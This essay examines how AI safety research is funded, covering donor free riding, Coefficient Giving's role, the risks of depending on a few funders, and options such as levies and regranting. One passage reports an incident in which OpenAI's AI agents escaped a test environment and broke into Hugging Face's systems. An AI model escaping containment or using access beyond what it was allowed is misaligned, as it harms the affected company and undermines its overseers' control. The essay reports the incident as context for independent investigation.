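In the pure model, a donor that wants a fixed total uses funging. GiveWell rejected funging because it would give individuals, who were expected to contribute tens of millions of dollars that year, a reason to stop supporting the charities. It chose splitting instead, under which Good Ventures would pay the full cost of the most valuable opportunities, $24.9 million, or half the cost of a wider set of good ones, whichever was larger. The half share was larger, at about $44.4 million. The policy lasted a year. From 2016, Good Ventures based its budget for these charities on its total giving and priorities, not on the size of their funding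 gaps.

Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that splitting treated other donors as adversaries before they had done anything wrong, and that a fair share should reflect how much richer Good Ventures was. In the first part of a series of essays, *GiveWell* (2016), he argued that crowding out other donors was good because they could then fund other causes. But in the third part he accepted one reason for caution. If Good Ventures paid for everything that was easy to explain to the public, it might spend its money quickly and have less for valuable projects that were harder to explain.

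This debate is good evidence that large donors recognise the incentive to free ride, but not that they act on it, since GiveWell and Good Ventures adopted policies to avoid doing so. Smaller donors seem to think about it less. GiveWell expected that most individuals would not notice the problem unprompted. In a second post that December, it reported that five long-time supporters of its charities whom it had consulted were not particularly worried about offsetting other people's gifts. One pointed out that all donations offset one another eventually, because a charity that receives too much one year will get a smaller recommendation the next.

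The dilemma is also sharper in global health than in AI safety. GiveWell publishes estimates of how much more money each charity can use, so Alice and Bob can agree on the size of the funding gap. Funders of AI safety research disagree about which projects are worth funding at all.

### When donors' money is not interchangeable

The pure model assumes that a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. Coefficient Giving rejects this for AI safety. In October 2025, it estimated that it could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the least valuable grants that Good Ventures would make.

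Coefficient Giving says that Good Ventures declines some opportunities, possibly including conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy. It also says that policy groups benefit from donors who suit their audience, so a group working on European policy may need European donors. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* adds political campaigns, which foundations cannot fund, and more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that don't want to appear to be under American influence.

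Many organisations also want less than half of their money to come from one donor. When an outside donor gives a dollar, Good Ventures can then give another, which is the opposite of crowding out. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in Good Ventures' marginal grant and 3 units in a grant to one of these organisations. The outside dollar does 3 units of good, and Good Ventures can move a dollar from its marginal grant to this one, which adds 2 more, so the outside donor has added 5 units in all. If the grant were only as good as Good Ventures' marginal one, moving that dollar would add nothing.

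The estimate comes from an organisation that advises donors and wants more of them, and the article gives no calculation for the range. The estimate also describes the opportunities open to donors who ask for advice, not the average gift. Even so, the reasons are plausible and do not depend on the exact numbers.

The model can partly explain this. A donor whose dollars achieve five times as much has five times the dropout value of an equally rich donor with the same tastes, so outside donors should be more willing to contribute. But donors who cared only about results would keep funding these opportunities until the advantage disappeared. The remaining advantage of 2 to 5 times suggests that few such donors exist or that most of them don't know about the opportunities.

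Crowding out is also harder to interpret when donors fund different public goods. If an outside donor supports a group that Good Ventures would never fund, Good Ventures has no grant to that group to cut. The two donors may show no crowding out even if both care only about results.

### Giving more because others are coming

So far, Coefficient Giving has not cut back as other donors have arrived. Berger reported that it directed over 50% more money across all causes in 2025, while the amount from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million. These figures imply that Good Ventures' own giving grew from roughly $570 million to $800 million. Its assets were also growing, so it might have given even more without the other donors, but the increase rules out a large overall cut.

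Coefficient Giving has even cited expected giving by other donors as a reason to spend more. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it says it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from others, so it wants to fund the best opportunities now and help charities grow enough to use the later money.

A donor who cares only about results could do this too, even though it looks like the opposite of free riding. Suppose a donor has 300 to spend over two years and wants a cause to receive the same total each year.

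| Others' gifts, first and second year | Donor's gifts, first and second year | Total in each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 150 and 150 | 250 |
| 100 and 300 | 250 and 50 | 350 |

When others plan to give 200 more in the second year, the donor gives 100 more in the first year and 100 less in the second. Someone who looked only at the first year would see no crowding out. The test is therefore whether Coefficient Giving reduces its spending once the expected donors arrive. It describes the global health increase as a "one-off surge", which fits this explanation. Coefficient Giving wants to keep expanding its AI safety funding as long as it finds good opportunities. It has a separate reason to hurry, because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years.

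Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Its low spending in those years was therefore not necessarily free riding. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as its main limit. If an outside donor pays for a project that its staff have already approved, Coefficient Giving's own money may go unspent until they find another, but a gift to a project they had no time to examine does not displace any of its spending.

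### What companies gain from safety research

A company may pay for safety research even if it cares nothing about the public, because part of the research is a private good. Customers want products that follow instructions and don't leak their data. A good safety record may also help the company recruit staff and persuade regulators to trust it.

Suppose the first dollar that a company spends on safety research earns it $2, and the return falls steadily until it reaches $1 at $50 million. The company spends $50 million however much others provide, unless their work can replace its own. If a donor pays for $10 million of the same work and the company gets the same benefit from it, the company can cut its own spending by $10 million, in which case the donation only increases the company's profits. The company spends nothing on research that earns it nothing, so a donor's money for that research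 adds to the total in full.

Donors who care about results should therefore fund work with little commercial value. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants fit this prediction. Coefficient Giving supports Epoch AI's public data on AI progress because companies often have "little commercial incentive" to produce such data. It also paid for Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of test problems that evaluators use to check new models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. AI companies benefit from these tests without having paid to develop them.

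Research can move from one kind to the other. Theorem started as a non-profit, with support from Coefficient Giving, to develop ways to prove that AI-written code is correct. It is now a startup with private investors, who presumably expect customers to pay for the work.

Building AI systems and studying their safety can also be hard to separate. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2022 that researchers need models close to the state of the art to study the safety problems those models have. On that view, the money a company spends on a new model pays for both a product and a research tool. But the new model may also create some of the risk that the research is meant to reduce, much as Kotchen's donors cause the damage they pay to offset.

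If customers and regulators reward the safest AI company, each company has its own reason to invest in safety. But if an accident at one company leads to strict rules for all of them, safety is a public good within the industry, and each company can free ride on the others' caution. Companies publish too little about their safety spending to show which effect is stronger, or whether they spend less when philanthropists spend more.

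### Small donors and people who accept lower pay

The pure model cannot plausibly explain small gifts. With total funding of $505 million, someone who has $1 million a year to spend would give only if they wanted more than 99.8% of their full income to go to AI safety. Even if their money did five times as much good as other donors', the threshold would be 99%.

Warm glow explains these gifts much more easily, and status and belonging may matter too. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. After billions of dollars had come into its causes, one supporter commenting on *Despite billions of extra funding* worried that people who gave 10% of their salary might feel looked down on at the movement's events. Donors who cared only about total provision would not mind being looked down on.

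But some small donors may care about results and fund projects that large funders overlook. *We need unhobbled donors* urges individuals to give quickly to neglected projects before larger donors arrive. If a project needs $20,000 and no large funder knows about it, whether it happens depends on a small donor's gift. In that case, the relevant total is the funding for that project, not the $505 million for the whole field.

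People who work for less than they could earn elsewhere also contribute. A researcher who takes a $200,000 job at a non-profit instead of a $600,000 job at an AI company gives up $400,000 a year before tax. A pure altruist would consider leaving once others provided enough research, whereas someone motivated by warm glow might stay. Taking the lower salary doesn't by itself prove warm glow, because the researcher may prefer the non-profit's work or have skills that money can't easily replace.

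More funding could displace some of this donated labour. Coefficient Giving now encourages organisations to raise salaries to compete for talented staff. An organisation that raises 50 researchers' salaries by $100,000 each spends an extra $5 million a year, but this adds to research only if the raises attract or keep people who would otherwise work elsewhere.

### What new wealthy donors should change

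The pure model predicts that as donors from Anthropic and OpenAI arrive, smaller donors will stop giving, other existing donors will give less, and total funding will rise by less than the new gifts.

As a rough illustration, if Moskovitz and Tuna's 2026 budget is $2 billion, a taste of about 61% fits their $1 billion gift to AI safety. If new donors added $1 billion a year and only the couple responded, they would cut their gift by about $390 million, so total funding would rise by $610 million. They would stop giving to AI safety once the new gifts reached about $2.5 billion a year. If donors gave mainly for warm glow, total funding would rise by nearly the full amount of the new gifts. It could rise by more if new donors enabled organisations to accept more money from Good Ventures.

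A similar question has come up in global health. After the $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's charities, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that some donors might take their money elsewhere and called some of that reaction "perfectly rational". In comments on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, someone involved with another global health fund suggested that GiveWell's other donors could now support different organisations. A GiveWell employee replied that this assumed GiveWell could not use more money. Many people had thought that GiveWell could give away only $500–600 million in 2026, but it roughly doubled its plans when it expected more funding. Both commenters had a stake in the answer, and neither showed how many donors had left.

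The end of the restrictions on selling Anthropic's shares could provide a better test of the model for AI safety funding. Canelakes reports that company results could bring the date forward, but the date does not depend on how much money AI safety research needs. Researchers could therefore compare existing donors' gifts before and after the new money arrives, with less risk that a sudden need for funding increased both those gifts and the new money. Ribar and Wilhelm had no such source of variation in their study of relief charities.

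Anthropic's matching scheme allows another comparison, because the company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge but only one for newer staff. Giving a dollar to charity therefore costs longer-serving employees 25 cents and newer ones 50 cents. In the pure model, this gives longer-serving employees twice the dropout value of newer ones with the same wealth and tastes, so they should be less likely to stop giving as the total rises. They are also likely to be richer, so a fair comparison must adjust for wealth.

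A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading, because Coefficient Giving has already changed its spending in anticipation of the new money. The data should therefore start well before 2026. Rising share prices could also hide crowding out. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a rise in AI share prices would increase both the new donors' gifts and the existing donors' ability to give. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 four days later, so these effects could be large.

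A convincing test would need records of each donor's yearly payments to each organisation, rather than multi-year commitments, as well as gifts to other causes and some measure of the donor's wealth. A small donor's switch from AI safety to animal welfare still counts as crowding out for AI safety, but a switch within the field from a well-funded laboratory to a neglected policy group does not.

Much of this information is private. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* notes that even the total amount of philanthropic funding is hard to know exactly, and donor-advised funds do not have to reveal who recommended each grant. Funds that collect money from many people, such as Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, could publish each year how many donors gave in each size range, without naming anyone. If small donors left those funds as large gifts arrived, researchers could survey them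 to learn whether they had stopped giving, moved to another cause or found a project that the new donors had missed.

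## What dependence on a few funders does, and what could widen the base

When one funder supplies most of a field's money, that funder's mistakes and changes of plan affect the whole field. Grantees are equally exposed whether other rich people don't give because they are free riding or because they have never heard of AI safety.

### Following the largest donor

Coefficient Giving solicits new projects as well as choosing among the proposals it receives. Its *Project Tailwind*, for example, is a call for founders to start AI safety organisations that work on problems "that no one owns". This can fill gaps, but it also gives more weight to one organisation's view of the field. If its staff underrate an approach, few other funders can pay for it on a large scale.

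Smaller donors may add to this influence by following the largest one. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated selection of collective action*, studied this tendency in an experiment with 240 participants, mostly students, in groups of four. In the main version, the members had 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens in each of 12 rounds and could put them into any of eight projects. A project succeeded only if it received at least 132 tokens, so a group could fund only one project per round, and no member could fund it alone. Members lost any tokens they put into a project that failed.

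Each member had a different favourite among the four best projects. If a project received exactly 132 tokens, the member who favoured it earned 171 points from it and the others earned 159 each. Every token a member kept was worth 2 points, so someone with 34 tokens would earn 68 by keeping them all and would do better to give them all to another member's favourite if that project needed them. In the pure model, people give less when others give more, whereas in this experiment nobody wanted to give to a project unless others did too.

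Groups reached the target in 57% of rounds, and in about 96% of those rounds they funded the richest member's favourite. The pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen the others' choices. The three poorer members together put an average of 42 tokens into the richest member's favourite and between 8 and 23 into each of their own. *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, the working paper by Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues on the same experiment, adds that the richest member's favourite won even when that member had not given the most early on. People seem to have chosen it because they expected others to choose it.

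The choice also tended to last. Of the 60 groups in all versions of the experiment, only two ever switched from one successful project to another.

Having an obvious leader probably helped groups agree. When members had different favourites but equal endowments, they reached the target in only 34% of rounds. The richest members also gave the most. In the groups that succeeded most often, they gave an average of 62 of their 76 tokens, while the poorest gave 24 of their 34.

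In the experiment, however, the others lost only 12 points by following the richest member, whereas a donor who follows Coefficient Giving may pass over a project they consider far more valuable. AI safety donors also don't have to agree on a single project. The experiment is most relevant to new organisations that need several donors before they can open. The working paper compares this with global health, where other donors look to the Gates Foundation before deciding what to fund, and warns that this can reduce the variety of projects that get money.

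### When a funder changes course

In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. It had not run out of money, but Moskovitz explained that controversial areas took up his attention as well as his money and could harm his reputation. A grantee can therefore lose its main funder even if its work is going well and the funder is getting richer.

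A more sudden loss came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been funding AI safety and other causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to honour many of its grants. Some grantees also faced questions about money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studied AI risks, decided to return $1.25 million.

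The pure model predicts that when a donor leaves, other donors will replace part of the lost money. In the five-person example, when the richest person no longer cared enough to give, the others replaced 57% of the lost money, and total provision fell from 53.3 to 33.3.

Something similar happened after FTX collapsed, when Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications from stranded grantees. But the Future Fund was smaller than Open Philanthropy. If Coefficient Giving had stopped funding AI safety in 2025, other philanthropists would have had to more than triple their giving, from about $154 million to $505 million, to replace it. Donors who give for warm glow would have no reason to give more, and those who care about results would need time to examine the abandoned projects. An organisation with six months of savings might close before they finished.

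A dominant funder's reputation can also affect its grantees. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement many AI safety donors have ties to. A group that wants to advise the government may need a funder without those ties, and may struggle to find one.

### Funds that rise and fall with AI companies

A foundation that holds shares may have less to spend when markets fall. In 2022, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned giving to GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million after its main donors' assets lost value.

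Having several donors protects a field against this only if their wealth comes from different places. Two donors with 60 each and half-and-half tastes together provide 40. If one of them has everything in AI shares and those shares lose half their value, total provision falls only to 30, because the other donor gives more. If both have everything in AI shares, it falls to 20.

The new donors from OpenAI and Anthropic would all have much of their wealth in AI shares. If they paid out 10% a year, an 80% fall in those shares would cut their potential giving from about $42 billion a year to about $8 billion.

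Chen asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely such a fall was within two years. One cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Another thought funding might matter less after a crash, which is plausible if share prices fell because AI had stopped improving. If they fell because of price competition or a serious accident, the need for safety research could stay the same or grow.

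The exposure now reaches beyond AI safety. Coefficient Giving has promised some of the future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

### Who pays the people who examine AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW. Redwood could help at short notice because philanthropists, mainly Coefficient Giving, were already paying for its staff.

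TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the value of those companies. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Facebook shares, but much of the new money will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor with $1 billion of a company's shares would lose $10 million if a critical report lowered the share price by 1%. Even if the donor never threatens anyone, researchers may avoid conclusions they expect their funder to dislike.

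TNW does not report that Redwood's funding affected its findings. Berger also denies that his organisation serves one company's interests, and told the news site Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The conflict of interest is stronger if an investigator has to ask the same shareholders for money every year, and weaker if donors sell their shares before funding the investigator or pay several years of a grant in advance.

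### One large funder or two

A large funder has advantages. It can employ specialists, make a $160 million grant without waiting for partners, and accept that some of its projects will fail. It can also see most of the field's applications, which makes it less likely that two funders will pay for the same work.

A single donor has another advantage in the pure model, because they cannot free ride on anyone. Dividing a fortune between independent donors can therefore reduce total giving, as in the earlier two-person example. Dividing a grantmaker's staff does not have this effect, as long as each part has a fixed budget that it must spend on the cause.

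In July 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors asked whether the new AI money should double Coefficient Giving or create a second organisation of the same size. The adviser, who also runs a fund that could gain from such a change, preferred creating a second organisation but did not want the existing one to shrink.

One argument for having two funders is that grantees could turn to the second if the first rejected them or withdrew. The second could also specialise in grants that the first handles badly. Judging a $100,000 request from a new group takes different skills from judging a $100 million one, and the decision has to be much faster.

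The rest of the case is about speed. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025. Even if they doubled their giving every year, they would reach only about $5.7 billion in 2027, far less than the roughly $40 billion a year that the new donors might give. Much of that money could go unspent for years.

Critics of the proposal point out that experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new organisation might hire them away from the old one. If it hired people with the same background and opinions, it would bring little new judgement. New staff would probably also make worse grants at first, and the two organisations would need to spend time coordinating.

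A more serious objection is that an extra funder makes it more likely that somebody will pay for a harmful project. Some AI safety research could make AI more dangerous, for example by improving the abilities it is meant to measure. If several funders can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether the project goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose funders judge projects independently, and each has a 5% chance of approving a given harmful project and a 30% chance of rejecting a given good one.

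| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that everyone rejects the good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 54% | Almost zero |

A second funder removes most of the risk that the good project goes unfunded, but each additional funder further raises the risk that someone backs the harmful one. With these invented percentages, a handful of large funders does better than one or fifteen. The result would change if harmful projects did much more damage than good ones did good, or if funders tended to make the same mistakes. Supporters of the proposal reply that a few funders can warn one another about dangerous projects, while a lone funder has no peer to challenge its decisions.

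Where the second organisation gets its money matters as much as its independence. If Moskovitz and Tuna funded both organisations, grantees would have two chances to persuade a grantmaker, but they could still lose their funding if the couple lost money or changed their minds.

### Subsidies and matching

Governments can make giving cheaper by paying part of each gift. Whether this raises the total depends on how they fund the subsidy. Andreoni and Bergstrom compare two schemes that look almost the same.

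Suppose the government refunds half of every gift made by the two people with 60 each and half-and-half tastes. In one scheme, it taxes them equally to cover whatever the refunds cost. In the other, it sets a fixed tax in advance and spends whatever is left after the refunds on the public good.

| | No subsidy | Taxes adjust to cover refunds | Government spending adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax per person | 0 | 12 | 12 |
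| Gift per person | 20 | 24 | 16 |
| Refund per person | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Government spending on the public good, besides refunds | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total provision | 40 | 48 | 40 |

If the government raises taxes to fund the refund, one more unit of giving costs the giver 0.75 units, which is half a unit after the refund plus a quarter of a unit in extra tax. Total provision rises by a full unit, so the public good becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. If the government instead funds the refund by spending half a unit less on the public good, the giver pays only half a unit, but total provision also rises by only half a unit, so a full unit of the public good still costs the giver 1 unit.

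Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that in the scheme with adjusting taxes, a higher subsidy rate always raises total provision if private consumption and the public good are both normal goods. This holds even if some people give nothing. The other scheme leaves total provision unchanged only while nobody's tax exceeds their original gift. A government that wants more AI safety research should therefore not fund tax relief on donations by cutting its own research grants.

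A private donor who matches gifts also makes giving cheaper. Suppose others provide 60 units, so a person who has 60 gives nothing. If their employer then offers to add three units for each unit they give, the person gives 22.5 and the employer adds 67.5. The total rises from 60 to 150 if other donors don't respond. But if the employer would have given the 67.5 anyway, the offer adds only the person's 22.5.

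Anthropic's matching of its employees' donations adds money to charity as a whole only to the extent that Anthropic would otherwise have kept the matching shares or its employees would have given less. It adds money to AI safety only if employees choose that cause.

### Taxes and a levy on AI companies

Tax-funded research would bring in new money, because almost no taxpayers donate to such research themselves. Existing donors might still give less. If Moskovitz and Tuna offset government money at the same rate as they offset gifts from new donors, and nobody else responded, a $500 million programme would add about $305 million to total funding.

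A larger government programme would add a larger fraction of its budget to total funding. If a government spent $5 billion a year and every philanthropist stopped giving, total funding would still rise by about $3.5 billion. Government money would also make the field less dependent on share prices and on one couple's decisions. But a new government could cancel the programme as abruptly as a donor can withdraw, so losing the philanthropists would still harm the field.

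A levy on AI companies would work like a tax on non-contributors if it paid for research those companies would not have funded. Independent investigations of the companies are a good candidate. If the levy paid for work that makes products more reliable, a company could cut its own spending on that work, and total funding might not rise.

A levy would also give investigators money that companies could not withhold after an unwelcome finding. In a similar arrangement in the United States, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of government drug reviews since 1992. Critics worry that the regulator has become too eager to please the companies that pay them. An AI levy would face the same danger if companies had any say over who received the money.

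Charities would bear part of the cost because they own shares in these companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so a $1 billion levy on the company could reduce the foundation's wealth by up to $260 million. Even if the foundation would have spent a third of that on AI safety, the field would lose only about $87 million.

### Regranting and new donors

Regranting means giving money to another organisation or person who then chooses the final recipients. It spreads decisions among more people without necessarily adding money. If Coefficient Giving gave $50 million of its planned AI safety budget to ten regranters, total funding would stay the same, and all ten would lose this funding if Coefficient Giving stopped providing it. Regranting does add to research if the regranters find good projects that Coefficient Giving's staff had no time to examine, and the money would otherwise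 have gone unspent.

Giving through an intermediary can also help donors coordinate. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, tested this in an experiment where several projects competed for money and each needed a minimum amount. The intermediary increased contributions and the number of successful projects, but only when it had to pass the money to projects that benefited the group. A regranter who wants to attract new donors may therefore need to state clearly what the money can and cannot support.

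Lightcone Commons leaves more control with the donors. It connects them with projects, helps them split the cost and lets them rely on evaluators if they don't want to examine applications themselves. Splitting the cost makes it harder for each donor to wait for another to pay. But donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so grantees gain little protection against a sudden withdrawal.

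Recruiting new large donors adds money, although the pure model predicts that existing donors will offset part of it. How much this reduces dependence varies with how the new donors give. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving opened 13 funds to outside donors when it changed its name in 2025. A donor who uses one of these funds gets experienced staff, but the same organisation still chooses the grants. A donor who hires separate staff also brings new judgement, but decisions will be slower, and probably worse, at first.

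The most useful new donors would be people whose fortunes depend little on AI, since they could keep giving if AI shares collapsed and would have less to lose from a critical report. They may also be the hardest to recruit, because they are less likely to know the researchers or to have thought much about the problem. Some funding gaps will need individual donors in any case. Anthropic, for example, has ruled out using its new fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.
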